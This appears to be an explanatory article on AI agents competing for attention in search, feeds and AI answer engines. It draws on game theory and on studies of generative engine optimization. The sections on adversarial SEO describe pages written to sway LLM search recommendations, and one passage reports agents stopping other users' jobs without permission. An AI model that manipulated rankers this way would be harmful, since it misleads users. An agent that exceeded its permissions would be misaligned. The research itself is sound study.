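# AI agents competing for attention on a shared platform

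## What is an attention market, and who competes in it?

In an attention market, many suppliers compete for limited audience attention, which a platform allocates. Familiar examples are search engines, social media feeds, online marketplaces and advertising exchanges. Writers, shops and advertisers once did this work by hand or hired specialists. Many now leave it to optimizing agents, which are programs that change their owner's text, bids, prices or posts to raise a measured score, such as search rank or number of clicks. Several agents usually compete for the same place, and whatever one of them does changes what works for the others.

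Attention was scarce before the web existed. In a 1971 essay, excerpted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Herbert Simon compared information to rabbits. Just as a growing population of rabbits makes lettuce scarce, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", so somebody has to decide how to divide the attention available.

Simon also argued that information uses more of the recipient's resources than the supplier's. A newspaper, for example, takes time to read as well as money to buy. An agent that writes product descriptions for almost nothing reduces the supplier's expenses but not the time readers need. Readers already cope by ignoring most of what reaches them. On YouTube, even subscribers skip nine in ten of the uploads in their feed, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*.

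### From supplier to viewer

An attention market has suppliers who want to be seen, an audience with limited time, and a platform whose rule decides who appears where. Software can now play any of these parts. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) distinguishes document agents, which write or edit pages, from query agents, which search on a user's behalf, and ranker agents, which order the results. In the paper's experiments, search results got worse when the query agent and the ranker were of different types, such as a language model and a system that compares numerical representations of meaning. Document agents were also less successful at promoting their pages when they used a different language model from the ranker's.

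On platforms funded by advertising, the market also includes advertisers, who buy access to the audience. *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) gives a theoretical model of the price they pay. If an advertiser values a human view at *v* and a software view at nothing, and cannot tell the two apart, a view sells for *v*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of traffic that comes from software. For example, if a human view is worth one cent and 30% of traffic comes from software, each view sells for 0.7 cents.

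Suppose a small shop sells hiking boots and wants to reach people who search for waterproof ones. Google says its search engine works in stages. A crawler finds and downloads the shop's page, an indexing system analyzes and stores its content, and when somebody types a query, a serving system selects the most relevant pages, using factors such as the searcher's location and device. Google doesn't accept payment for ranking, so the shop has to improve its page and how other people respond to it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's 3 Pillars Of Search Ranking Via DOJ Documents* reproduces a Google slide that lists the inputs to ranking as the document's own content, what the rest of the web says about it, and how users interact with it.

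The shop's next try is a post on the social network X. In August 2026 X published the ranking code for its default feed, including the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X's notes to the code explain that the feed combines posts from accounts the reader follows with posts from strangers, and that a model predicts how likely the reader is to engage with each one. Engagement means any measured reaction, such as a click, a like, a reply or time spent watching. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer went through the code with the help of AI, reports that a few thousand posts enter, 50 survive the scoring, and 35 reach the reader. For each post, the model predicts the probabilities of about sixty separate reactions, and the code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The blog post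 lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, and −234 for a report to the moderators.

Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a particular reader will like the boot post, a 2% chance that they will reply and a 0.01% chance that they will report it. Those terms add up to 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.023, or about 0.127. Because the reader does not follow the shop, the code then multiplies the score by 0.75, which leaves 0.095. If the shop had posted twice, its second post would have kept only 62.5% of its score. The code can also help newcomers by lifting one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place. As several Slashdot readers pointed out, nobody outside X can check that the published code is the code that runs, but the design gives a fair idea of the ranking a posting agent faces.

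Finally, the shop can buy an ad. Google runs a separate auction for each location on the results page and gives every ad a score. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors in that score: the bid, the quality of the ad and of the page behind it, minimum thresholds, the closeness of the competition, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as additional links. In Google's example, seven advertisers score 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. An ad needs at least 0 to appear at all and at least 40 to appear above the search results, so two ads appear above the results, two appear lower down, and three don't appear. A shop with a score of 30 can bid more or improve its ad to reach the top.

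### What the platform can measure

The platform never finds out by any of these routes whether the boots keep water out. It relies on proxies: text that resembles the query, links, clicks, predicted replies, and bids. Google (2023) said this bluntly in internal slides that came out in the US government's antitrust case against it, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." Its search engine observed how people reacted to a page, treated a good reaction as a sign of a good page, and applied what it learned to later searches. Rankers built on language models can assess a page more directly, but they do so from its text, which the supplier controls.

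Reactions are hard to interpret even when everyone is honest. Another internal Google presentation (2023) gives the example of a searcher who clicks on three results. All three were probably bad, because the searcher would have stopped after finding the answer. According to a court exhibit released by the U.S. Department of Justice, Google does not simply rank by predicted clicks because people can easily manipulate clicks and because clicks are a poor guide to the user's experience.

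Feeds that rank posts by engagement have a similar problem. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users of X about their values and compared the answers with what the feed showed them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, apparently because people reply to what annoys them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants ranked their feeds by values they chose, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement order.

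So far this is only a gap between the proxy and the thing it stands for. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

YouTube once recommended videos by the number of clicks they received, which its *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* likened to recommending a television show by how many people had flipped past it. Clicks may have been a tolerable guide while nobody was aiming for them, but creators learned to make thumbnails that drew clicks whatever the video was like. In 2012 the site switched to watch time. YouTube says viewing time rose at once, and creators adapted again. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others padded theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that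 these tactics might well fail. It later added surveys asking viewers whether they were satisfied with what they had watched. Padding a video is a clear example of gaming, which means working to raise the platform's score without making the content better for the audience.

### How an agent finds out what wins

A creator who pads videos has a theory about how the platform ranks them, but an optimizing agent doesn't need one if it gets results back and can act on them.

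The oldest kind of agent adjusts numbers. Imagine a pricing program for the boot shop that keeps, for each price it might charge, an estimate of the daily profit. It charges $120, for which its estimate is $400, and earns $500. It then moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result:

new estimate = 400 + 0.1 × (500 − 400) = 410

Most days the program picks the price with the highest estimate, but occasionally it tries another in case conditions have changed. Q-learning, a common method of this kind, keeps a separate estimate for each action in each situation and counts future rewards as well as immediate ones. The program doesn't need any information about rivals. If a competitor cuts its price, the shop's profits fall and the program lowers its estimates.

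Language models made it possible to do something similar with words. One way is to show a model the results and have it rewrite the text, without changing the model itself. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated a population of documents that compete like this. It studied generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of editing content so that AI systems that answer or recommend will cite or choose it. In each round, one language model ranked the documents for a query. A statistical model then compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and citation density, and picked the five that best separated the two groups. A second language model rewrote an average of 29% of the lower-ranked documents to bring those features closer to the top group's average, under instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The simulation ran for twenty rounds.

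A third model, from a different developer, judged the quality of the documents. At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to be somewhat better. After twenty rounds, this correlation had weakened in all six subject areas, most of all for general web questions, where it fell from about 0.20 to 0.10. When Gao and colleagues had the documents rewritten toward randomly chosen features instead, the correlation held steady in two of the three areas they tried and weakened much less in the third, so rewriting alone does not explain the drop. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law in a small simulated market. Resemblance to the winners became a weaker sign of quality, though average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail.

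People do much the same without statistics. Nachimovsky and colleagues cite ranking competitions among human authors, among language-model agents, and between the two. In all of them, the losers copied the winner, which made the documents more alike.

The remaining way is to train the language model itself on which texts ranked well. *RLRF* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning. The model writes a text, a ranker ranks it against competing texts, and training shifts the model towards the kind of writing that ranked well. The rewriter in *CHASE* has to be told each time what to aim for, whereas a model trained this way applies what it learned to every new text. The skill also transferred to rankers that weren't used in training. This is compatible with the finding that document agents do better when they share a language model with the ranker, since an advantage can shrink with an unfamiliar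 ranker without disappearing.

### Two sellers and the temptation to exaggerate

These agents are all learning, so each competes against others whose strategies change. Their strategies can settle into what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant gains by changing only their own. A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome for anyone.

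Suppose the boot shop has one rival, and the two compete for customers worth $10,000 a month in profit. If both describe their boots honestly, each gets half. If only one exaggerates, it gets nine tenths. Exaggerating costs a shop $2,000 a month in returns and refunds. The table gives the shop's profit first and the rival's second, in thousands of dollars.

| | Rival is honest | Rival exaggerates |
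|---|---|---|
| **Shop is honest** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Shop exaggerates** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the rival is honest, the shop earns 7 by exaggerating and 5 by being honest. If the rival exaggerates, the shop earns 3 by exaggerating too and 1 by being honest. The shop therefore earns more by exaggerating whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both exaggerate and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had been honest. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium is for both to exaggerate.

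The answer can change when the shops compete repeatedly. Suppose both start out honest, and each threatens to exaggerate forever once the other has done so. The first shop to exaggerate gains 2 this month and loses 2 in every later month. If it values next month's dollar at a fraction *d* of this month's, the later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today, so staying honest is at least as profitable when *d* is one half or more. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models the manipulation of AI search rankings as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which attacks cost something and may fail, and manipulation degrades the market.

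Some attention markets may never settle. Nachimovsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which competing publishers could no longer reach an equilibrium once users phrased the same need in more ways. Each edit that helps with one phrasing gives competitors an opening on another, so publishers keep editing.

When both shops exaggerate, they waste a combined $4,000 a month and divide the customers exactly as before. This is an arms race, a competition in which each side's extra effort mainly cancels the others'. How much they waste depends on how sharply attention responds to effort, which economists describe with a contest formula. The suppliers would gladly stop if they could trust each other to do the same.

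The same numbers can describe a choice about price, where "honest" means charging a high price and "exaggerate" means undercutting. The shops still prefer 5 each to 3 each, but now the threat of retaliation deters them from undercutting each other, so customers pay more for boots. Economists call this tacit collusion when competitors sustain an outcome that favours them without any agreement. They call a price supracompetitive when it is above the one that a single round of ordinary competition would produce. Experiments are needed to find out whether learning algorithms reach this outcome unprompted.

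A platform that wants to help its audience has to know whether its problem is false claims or weak price competition. If every seller can immediately see what the others are doing, a shop can rebut a rival's false claim within the day. But it can match a rival's discount just as fast, so the rival has little reason to offer one.

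## Why do agents keep optimizing when the gains cancel out?

The boot shop and its rival could only exaggerate or stay honest. Sellers usually also choose how much effort to make, and economists study that choice with a model that Gordon Tullock devised to explain spending on lobbying. Several contestants compete for a prize worth *V*. Each unit of effort costs *c*, and a contestant's share of the prize equals its share of everyone's effort. If contestant *i* makes effort xᵢ and total effort is X, then

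profit of *i* = V × xᵢ / X − c × xᵢ

Suppose the prize is $100 of daily profit from people who search for waterproof boots, and a unit of effort is a page of text that costs $1 to produce. If both shops publish one page, each takes half the prize and keeps $49. But a shop that publishes nine pages against the rival's one takes nine tenths of the prize and keeps $81. That leaves the rival with $9, so it publishes more too. The escalation stops when one more page would bring in exactly what it costs:

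V × (X − xᵢ) / X² = c

When all *n* contestants are alike, X is *n* times the effort of each, and the solution is

effort of each = (n − 1)V / (n²c)

total spending = (n − 1)V / n

This is the contest's Nash equilibrium. The table works it out for two and for ten sellers, at two different costs per page.

| Sellers | Cost per page | Pages each | Spending each | Total spending | Net profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
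| 2 | $1.00 | 25 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 10 | $1.00 | 9 | $9 | $90 | $1 |
| 2 | $0.10 | 250 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 10 | $0.10 | 90 | $9 | $90 | $1 |

Ten sellers spend $9 each, or $90 in total, competing for $100. None of them gains by quitting, because a seller that stops saves $9 but loses its $10 share.

The lower half of the table shows the effect of a tool that makes text ten times cheaper for both shops. Output rises tenfold, while spending and shares stay the same. Each shop still has a strong reason to buy the tool. If only the boot shop has it, the same equations give that shop 91% of the prize and a net profit of about $83, while the rival makes 83 cents. The rival therefore buys the tool too, and each shop's profit returns to the $25 it made before either had it.

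Suppose shares depend on effort raised to a power *r*, which measures how sharply attention responds to effort. Each contestant then spends *r* times as much as when *r* is 1. Two sellers together spend the whole $100 at stake when *r* is 2, but only $25 when *r* is one half. A results page where the top link gets nearly all the clicks resembles the case where *r* is 2.

This spending need not be wasted. Tullock's formula assumes that effort benefits only the contestant, which is often false in an attention market. If the shop spends its $25 on standing the boots in a stream and publishing the results, buyers learn something, even if the rival does the same and the shares stay the same. Society gains whenever a unit of effort is worth more to the audience than it costs to produce. Better information may also enlarge the prize by persuading more people to buy boots. Pages can therefore improve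 for readers even when sellers' gains cancel out, and average quality did rise in retail in the simulated market of Gao and colleagues.

### From one optimizer to ten

Early tests of generative engine optimization (GEO) mostly had one optimizer, whose rivals changed nothing. *GEO* (2023), by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, named the practice and reported its best-known result, a visibility gain of up to 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes the test behind that result. For each of 10,000 queries, Aggarwal's team gave a language model the top five Google results and had it write an answer. They then rewrote one of the five pages and measured its share of the answer's words, giving earlier words more weight. Adding quotations raised the share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 40%. Since the shares add up to 100%,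 the other four pages together lost what the rewritten page gained.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested what happens when the rivals optimize too. They assembled about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six areas: three kinds of product (retail goods, video games and books) and three kinds of question (general web questions, news and debates). A language model received the competing documents for each query and wrote an answer that cited them. The researchers' measure is how many places a document moves up in the order of citations, so a document that goes from fourth to second has a gain of 2. At an adoption rate α, meaning that a share α of the documents have adopted the method,

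gain(α) = average over adopters of (place when nobody rewrites − place when a share α rewrites)

They averaged this within each query and then across queries.

Most methods did little even when only one competitor used them. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and area produced a statistically significant improvement, and all three involved products. The most successful method put a structured summary, addressed to language models, at the top of the document. It raised retail products by an average of 0.36 places, moving 26% of them up and 13% down and leaving 61% where they were. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method worked, and every rewriting method pushed retail products down on average. Both are small models from 2024, so current systems may respond differently.

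The order in which the model received the documents mattered far more. Putting an unchanged retail product first in the list raised it 2.77 places, and for general web questions the gain was 0.87 of a place. A seller who wants an AI system's recommendation therefore still has to compete for a high position in the search that supplies the system's documents.

Puerto and colleagues then took the two best methods, in retail and video games, and raised the number of adopters from one in ten to all ten. The average gain fell steadily and approached zero at full adoption. It has to be zero when everybody adopts, however good or bad the rewriting is, because the positions in a fixed list always add up to the same total. For the same reason, the measure cannot detect an improvement in all the documents at once. The decline before that point is more informative, because it shows early adopters gaining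 at the expense of those who had not yet adopted, and losing that advantage as the others caught up.

Each seller can only choose between rewriting its text and leaving it alone while others rewrite theirs. The gain is zero compared with a world in which nobody optimizes, but no single seller can choose that world, so a zero gain doesn't give a seller a reason to stop.

*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quantifies that choice. The researchers used sets of five pages and had software rewrite zero to four of a page's rivals. They used the same kind of visibility measure as Aggarwal's team. The table shows the page's share of the answer in percent.

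| What the page does | No rival rewrites | Average over all levels of rival rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Adds statistics | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Uses AutoGEO, a system that learns rewriting rules from citations | 27.2 | 24.8 |

Competition lowers every row, but the gaps between the rows hardly change. Adding statistics gains a page 3.1 points when rivals leave their pages unchanged and 3.7 points on average when rivals may rewrite too. For AutoGEO, the gains are 7.2 and 6.8 points. Rewriting therefore still helps, although much of the benefit is now avoiding a loss. Once all four rivals had rewritten, a page that used any single technique was less visible than an untouched page had been at the start. The penalty for not rewriting depends on the system that writes the answers. It was about one point instead of two with Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model from Meta.

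### When manipulation shrinks the prize

In Tullock's contest, the sellers divide $100 no matter how hard they compete, but manipulation can also destroy part of the prize. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, built 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news sites, some with text meant to sway a language model's choice. They asked two commercial AI search engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for recommendations. When an invented camera competed with real ones from established brands, manipulation raised the rate at which Bing recommended it from 34% to 59%, slightly above the rate for the real cameras.

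In the next experiment, four invented products competed, and the number using manipulation varied. However many were already doing so, an honest product gained by joining in. Yet every product got fewer recommendations than when all four were honest. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when it faced several manipulative pages. Something similar happened when language models chose between news plugins, which are add-ons that fetch articles. A single provider could persuade Claude to choose its plugin, but when several tried, Claude went back to a neutral plugin or picked none.

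This is the prisoner's dilemma of the two boot shops, with payoffs measured on commercial products. The evidence has limits. The researchers told the search engines to look at their own website, so the pages didn't have to rank in ordinary results. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and was adding protections in 2024, and the systems have changed since. No real sellers took part, so the experiment shows what sellers would have gained from manipulation but not how many would have chosen it.

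### What would make sellers hold back

When the boot shops competed repeatedly, fear of retaliation could keep them honest. Xiyang Hu's *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* works out when that fear is enough in AI search. Two sellers split a market worth 1. Manipulating costs *c* per round and succeeds with probability *p*, in which case the manipulator takes everything. If both succeed in the same round, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its size, because users trust the results less. With the boot shops' threat of permanent retaliation, and *d* again standing for the value of next round's dollar, restraint holds when

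d ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

With a manipulation cost of 0.05, a success rate of 50% and a market that shrinks to 40% of its original size, the threshold is 0.62. If manipulation is free, the threshold rises to 0.77. If the market also doesn't shrink, the threshold rises to 1, which no seller can meet, because permanent manipulation by all sellers wouldn't reduce their profits and so the threat of it wouldn't deter anyone.

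Cheap text therefore does more harm here than in Tullock's contest, where it left spending unchanged. Hu cites earlier manipulation experiments in which running the models cost roughly $15, $50 and $450. For a group of queries that earns $100,000, a cost of $15 makes *c* equal to 0.00015, and the only remaining deterrent is the damage to the market. If a seller pays the 0.05 once, for a piece of software, instead of in every round, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.62 to 0.73. Milder retaliation also weakens restraint, and the threshold is 0.80 when the other seller retaliates only once and then forgives.

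A partly effective defence can increase manipulation. Suppose manipulation succeeds 90% of the time, with the same cost and shrinkage as before. The threshold is 0.58, so sellers with a *d* of 0.6 don't manipulate, because if both did so this effectively, they would badly damage the market they share. If the platform improves its filters and cuts the success rate to 50%, the threshold rises to 0.62 and the same sellers start manipulating. Cutting the rate to 20% lowers the threshold to 0.45, and they stop again.

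These results all come from a model that makes restraint easier to sustain, because each seller sees exactly what the other did. A real shop sees only that its ranking or traffic has dropped, and has to guess whether a rival cheated or the platform changed something. When sellers differ, restraint also depends on the one with the most to gain from breaking it, perhaps because its manipulation works better or costs less, or because its owner is impatient. Hu does find that each seller gains less from manipulation when many do it, because they split the proceeds, but by then the market has already lost most of its restraint.

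### One agent for everybody

A single agent acting for all ten sellers would have no reason to spend $90 on dividing $100. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user (the coordinator) with a separate agent for each user, though the resources were not audience attention. In each of the 77 scenarios, several users shared a resource that could not satisfy them all: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code before a deadline.

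In all four settings, teams of separate agents did worse for the group than the coordinator. In the computing budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

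The agents in these experiments mostly failed through inactivity rather than an arms race. As the number of teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. Under Tullock's formula, each contestant also does less as the number of contestants grows, but total effort rises, whereas here the group's output fell. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models did interfere with others, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission roughly four to seven times per run. Yet runs with this sort of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because some agent was setting priorities. The experiments are good evidence that separate agents coordinate badly over a scarce resource, but they provide little evidence about effort that cancels out.

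Two remedies worked, a common leader and common instructions, and users could accept them because their requests left room for compromise. Sellers who all want the top position have less room. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to favour the most valuable work, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. In the clinic, better instructions to every agent raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. In an attention market, a leader who told all the sellers to stop competing might soon be setting their prices as well.

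### Optimizing against the optimizers

Without an agreement to stop, the obvious move for a seller is to study what competitors have done and do something else. Sourirajan and colleagues at the bank Capital One built a system for this that can combine fifteen rewriting techniques, such as adding quotations, shortening the text or listing pros and cons, in 32,768 ways. For each training example, a statistical search tried up to 50 combinations, rewrote the page with each one and had a language model answer the query five times to measure how visible the page became. The researchers then trained a small language model on the results to read the query and all the competing pages, reason about them and pick a combination. The model isn't told how many rivals have optimized, so it has to look for traces such as newly added statistics.

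The system gave a page 32.6% of the answer when no rivals were optimizing, compared with 28.0% for the best earlier method. As the number of optimizing rivals rose from none to all four, its share fell by 11.4%, the slowest decline of any method in the test. But the answers' average score for faithfulness to the original sources, as judged by a language model, fell from 8.3 with no rewriting to 4.9. Sourirajan and colleagues reply that the score penalizes any departure from the original page, including true and useful additions, and that their instructions forbade invented facts. Both points are fair, but neither shows how much of the added material was true.

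The rivals in this experiment also chose from a fixed mix of older methods and never reacted. If all five pages used the new system, their shares would average 20% again, because the shares must add up to 100%. Like the cheaper writing tool in Tullock's contest, the system is worth a great deal to the first seller that has it. Each round gives someone a reason to pay for the next improvement. Puerto and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the shrinking gains in their own tests.

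Martinez argues that studies with a single optimizing seller cannot predict what happens once a method spreads, because rewriting one page changes the results of the pages around it. He recommends testing every method on 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of pages and measuring the effect on both treated and untreated pages.

Most GEO research also keeps the set of competing documents fixed, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). This isolates the effect of the wording but skips the stage at which a search system decides which documents to pass to the language model. An experiment called SAGEO Arena, which Martinez describes, included that stage, using 171,003 documents. Rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top twenty search results, and final citations fell by 6%. A seller can thus make a page more persuasive to the language model but lose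 visibility overall, because the page reaches the model less often. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) tests rewriting outside the laboratory by publishing rewritten pages for 80 fictional brands and observing how AI search engines rank them.

Owners who watch only their own results can credit their method for growth that came from the whole market. Martinez discusses a website that optimized some of its pages for AI answers and whose visits from ChatGPT then grew 5.7-fold. Visits to the pages it had left alone grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After allowing for that growth, the analysts attributed a 1.8-fold increase to the optimization, but a cautious check on the timing did not rule out chance.

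## Does the race improve content or only its ranking?

A shop that wants to rank higher can improve its page or make the same page look better to the ranking system. Most systems reward both, but only the first helps readers. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) work out how creators divide their effort when a platform ranks by engagement.

### Why quality and clickbait rise together

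In their model, each creator makes one post and chooses an amount of quality, *q*, and an amount of gaming, *g*, such as sensational wording. The platform shows a user the post with the highest engagement score among those the user would accept, and the creator of that post earns 1. Users refuse any post that would leave them worse off than doing something else. In the simplest version,

engagement = q + g

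creator's cost = q + γg

user's benefit = q − g/t + α

Here γ, which is always below 1, is the cost of a unit of gaming when a unit of quality costs 1. *t* is the user's tolerance for gaming, and α is what a post is worth if its creator makes no effort.

Suppose *t* is 1, α is 0 and gaming costs half as much as quality. A post with a quality of 0.4 can include 0.4 of gaming before the user turns away. Adding that much gaming doubles the post's engagement at an extra cost of 0.2, while the same increase through quality would cost 0.4. Every creator who has invested in quality therefore adds as much gaming as users will tolerate. A creator who wants to add more has to raise quality first, so the best posts end up with the most clickbait.

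No fixed amount of effort is safe, because a rival could win by adding slightly more. At the equilibrium, each creator chooses at random within a range. With two creators and the numbers above, quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1/(1 + γ), and a creator at the top of the range spends the whole prize. On average the two creators together also spend the whole prize, as the two sellers did in Tullock's contest when *r* was 2. The user sees the better of the two posts, so

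average quality consumed = 2 / (3(1 + γ))

Quality is 0.67 when gaming is free and 0.44 when gaming costs half as much as quality. Making gaming more expensive lowers quality because creators never spend more than the prize is worth, and spending more of that money on gaming leaves less for the post.

Whether users would be better off with random recommendations depends on α. Suppose a post is worth 1 to the user before its creator has made any effort. The formulas of Immorlica and colleagues then give these results for two creators:

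| How the platform ranks | Cost of gaming (γ) | Average quality consumed | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| By quality alone | any | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| At random | any | 0 | 1.00 |

Under random recommendation, creators gain nothing by adding quality or clickbait, so they publish plain posts and users get the full benefit of 1. Under engagement ranking, when gaming is free, creators add clickbait until users are just barely willing to stay, which cancels both the original benefit of 1 and the benefit of any added quality. If α is zero or less, there is no original benefit to cancel, and users get a benefit of zero under both rules. Ranking by quality alone is an ideal, since platforms usually can't observe quality.

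Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform that publishes its ranking formula, as X has done, makes gaming easier and so may raise the average quality of what people consume. But this may not benefit users. In the table, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0 makes gaming easier and raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67, but the user's benefit falls from 0.08 to 0 because the extra gaming cancels out all of the improvement.

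These results assume that all users tolerate gaming equally. When tolerance varies widely, a creator has to target one group and can expect to win only that group, so it invests less. In some cases with *N* such groups, average quality is at most 1/*N*, compared with two thirds under quality ranking. Even engagement can then be lower than under quality ranking. In a version of the model based on watch time, however, engagement ranking can serve users better than random recommendation when there are two groups with fairly similar tolerances.

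The model also assumes that users can judge a post correctly before they open it, but clickbait often works because they can't. When users misjudge posts, creators can game without improving quality, so the link between gaming and quality should weaken.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for a link between gaming and quality in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalized feed and in a chronological one. They measured gaming by the author's anger, which readers rated from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the personalized feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For nonpolitical tweets, it was 0.05 in the personalized feed and close to zero in the chronological one.

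This is weak support, because likes are themselves a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the correlation will appear even when angry tweets are no better than calm ones. Many other emotions in the survey, including pleasant ones, were also correlated with more likes, which could mean that people like emotional tweets.

### Copying the winner

The creators in this model know exactly what the platform rewards, but most publishers see only who won. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) ask what a publisher should do with so little information.

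Suppose the ranking depends only on how often a page uses the word "waterproof", and that a page's score rises until the count reaches some ideal number, then falls. The boot shop uses the word twice, its rival uses it six times, and the rival wins. The ideal can't be two or fewer, because then the shop would have won. It could be three, six or ten.

The shop's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it could have earned had it known the rule. Raifer and colleagues assume that each publisher tries to minimize its largest possible regret. Any number above two might be ideal, so the shop could regret whichever one it passes over. Since every change costs a little, it tries the nearest candidate, which is three. If it loses to the same page again, it moves to four. The winner doesn't change its page, because the page may already be ideal.

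When all publishers behave like this, none of them can reduce its largest possible regret by changing only its own strategy. Game theorists call this a minimax-regret equilibrium. Raifer and colleagues prove that in this equilibrium, the losers of one round always move closer to that round's winner, whether or not the winner's page is any good. The proof doesn't exactly fit the most effective rankers, because their scores can have several peaks, but a publisher who can't see the ranking rule may still act as if there were only one peak.

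Raifer and colleagues also organized contests in which students in a course wrote documents for particular queries and revised them after seeing each ranking, without knowing the ranking rule. The students gradually made their documents more like the earlier winners. The researchers could predict with high accuracy, without the ranking rule, whether a losing document would win next, based on a few measures of how it had changed in relation to those winners.

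Copying the top-ranked page can leave some readers with nothing relevant. Suppose 60% of the people who search for "boots" want hiking boots and 40% want rain boots. Most search methods rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant, so a page about hiking boots comes first. If the publisher of the only rain-boot page copies it, nobody serves the other 40%. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, prove that ranking by probable relevance can stop being the best rule once publishers respond to it, although a platform can also write rules that steer them away from copying.

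### Contests with AI tools

Later contests let some of the students use AI. In *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024), 84 students competed over ten rounds on 30 topics. The search engine ranked each document for three phrasings of the same need. Every game had five competitors, including two GPT-3.5 bots that the students didn't know about. The researchers tested two rankers, one built on hand-chosen features and one on the neural network BERT. They ran two contests with each ranker, one that allowed AI tools and one that didn't.

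In all four, the losers' documents became more like the winners'. Students with AI tools produced documents that were less similar to the previous round's, whether or not those had won. But they did use winners as models, and 24 of the 44 prompts that students shared included at least one winning document.

Five crowd workers judged whether each student document was valid, meaning neither stuffed with keywords nor useless. At least three of the five considered 89% of the documents written with AI tools valid, compared with 85% of those written without them. When the researchers required four of the five to agree, the figures were 71% and 61%. AI help therefore didn't reduce quality and may have improved it, even though the contest rewarded only rank. These figures compare two groups of students and don't measure whether documents got better or worse from round to round.

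The winners in these contests also kept revising. Nachimovsky and Raiber connect this with a proof that competition for several phrasings may have no stable outcome. Suppose a page scores best for a phrasing when it devotes a share *p* of its text to that phrasing. With two publishers and three phrasings, a stable outcome exists only if *p* is at most one half. If *p* is larger, either publisher can win at least two of the phrasings whatever the other writes, so the loser always has a reason to rewrite.

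The proof doesn't fully explain the students' behaviour. When there are at least as many publishers as phrasings, each publisher can specialize and a stable outcome always exists, and these games had five competitors for three phrasings. Publishers who only respond to the last round may still cycle without reaching that outcome. A more ordinary explanation is that students who had won one phrasing kept editing to win the others. Winning all three was much harder with BERT, under which fewer than a tenth of the winning documents did so, compared with about two thirds under the other ranker.

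### Language models against each other

Contests among students are slow and expensive to repeat, so researchers have replaced the students with language models. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) introduced the simulator now called LEMSS and used it to create 22 contests. Each contest had 30 commercial queries and ran for 30 rounds, with four or five agents per query. The agents ran on small models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and each played a character, for example a professional editor or an English teacher.

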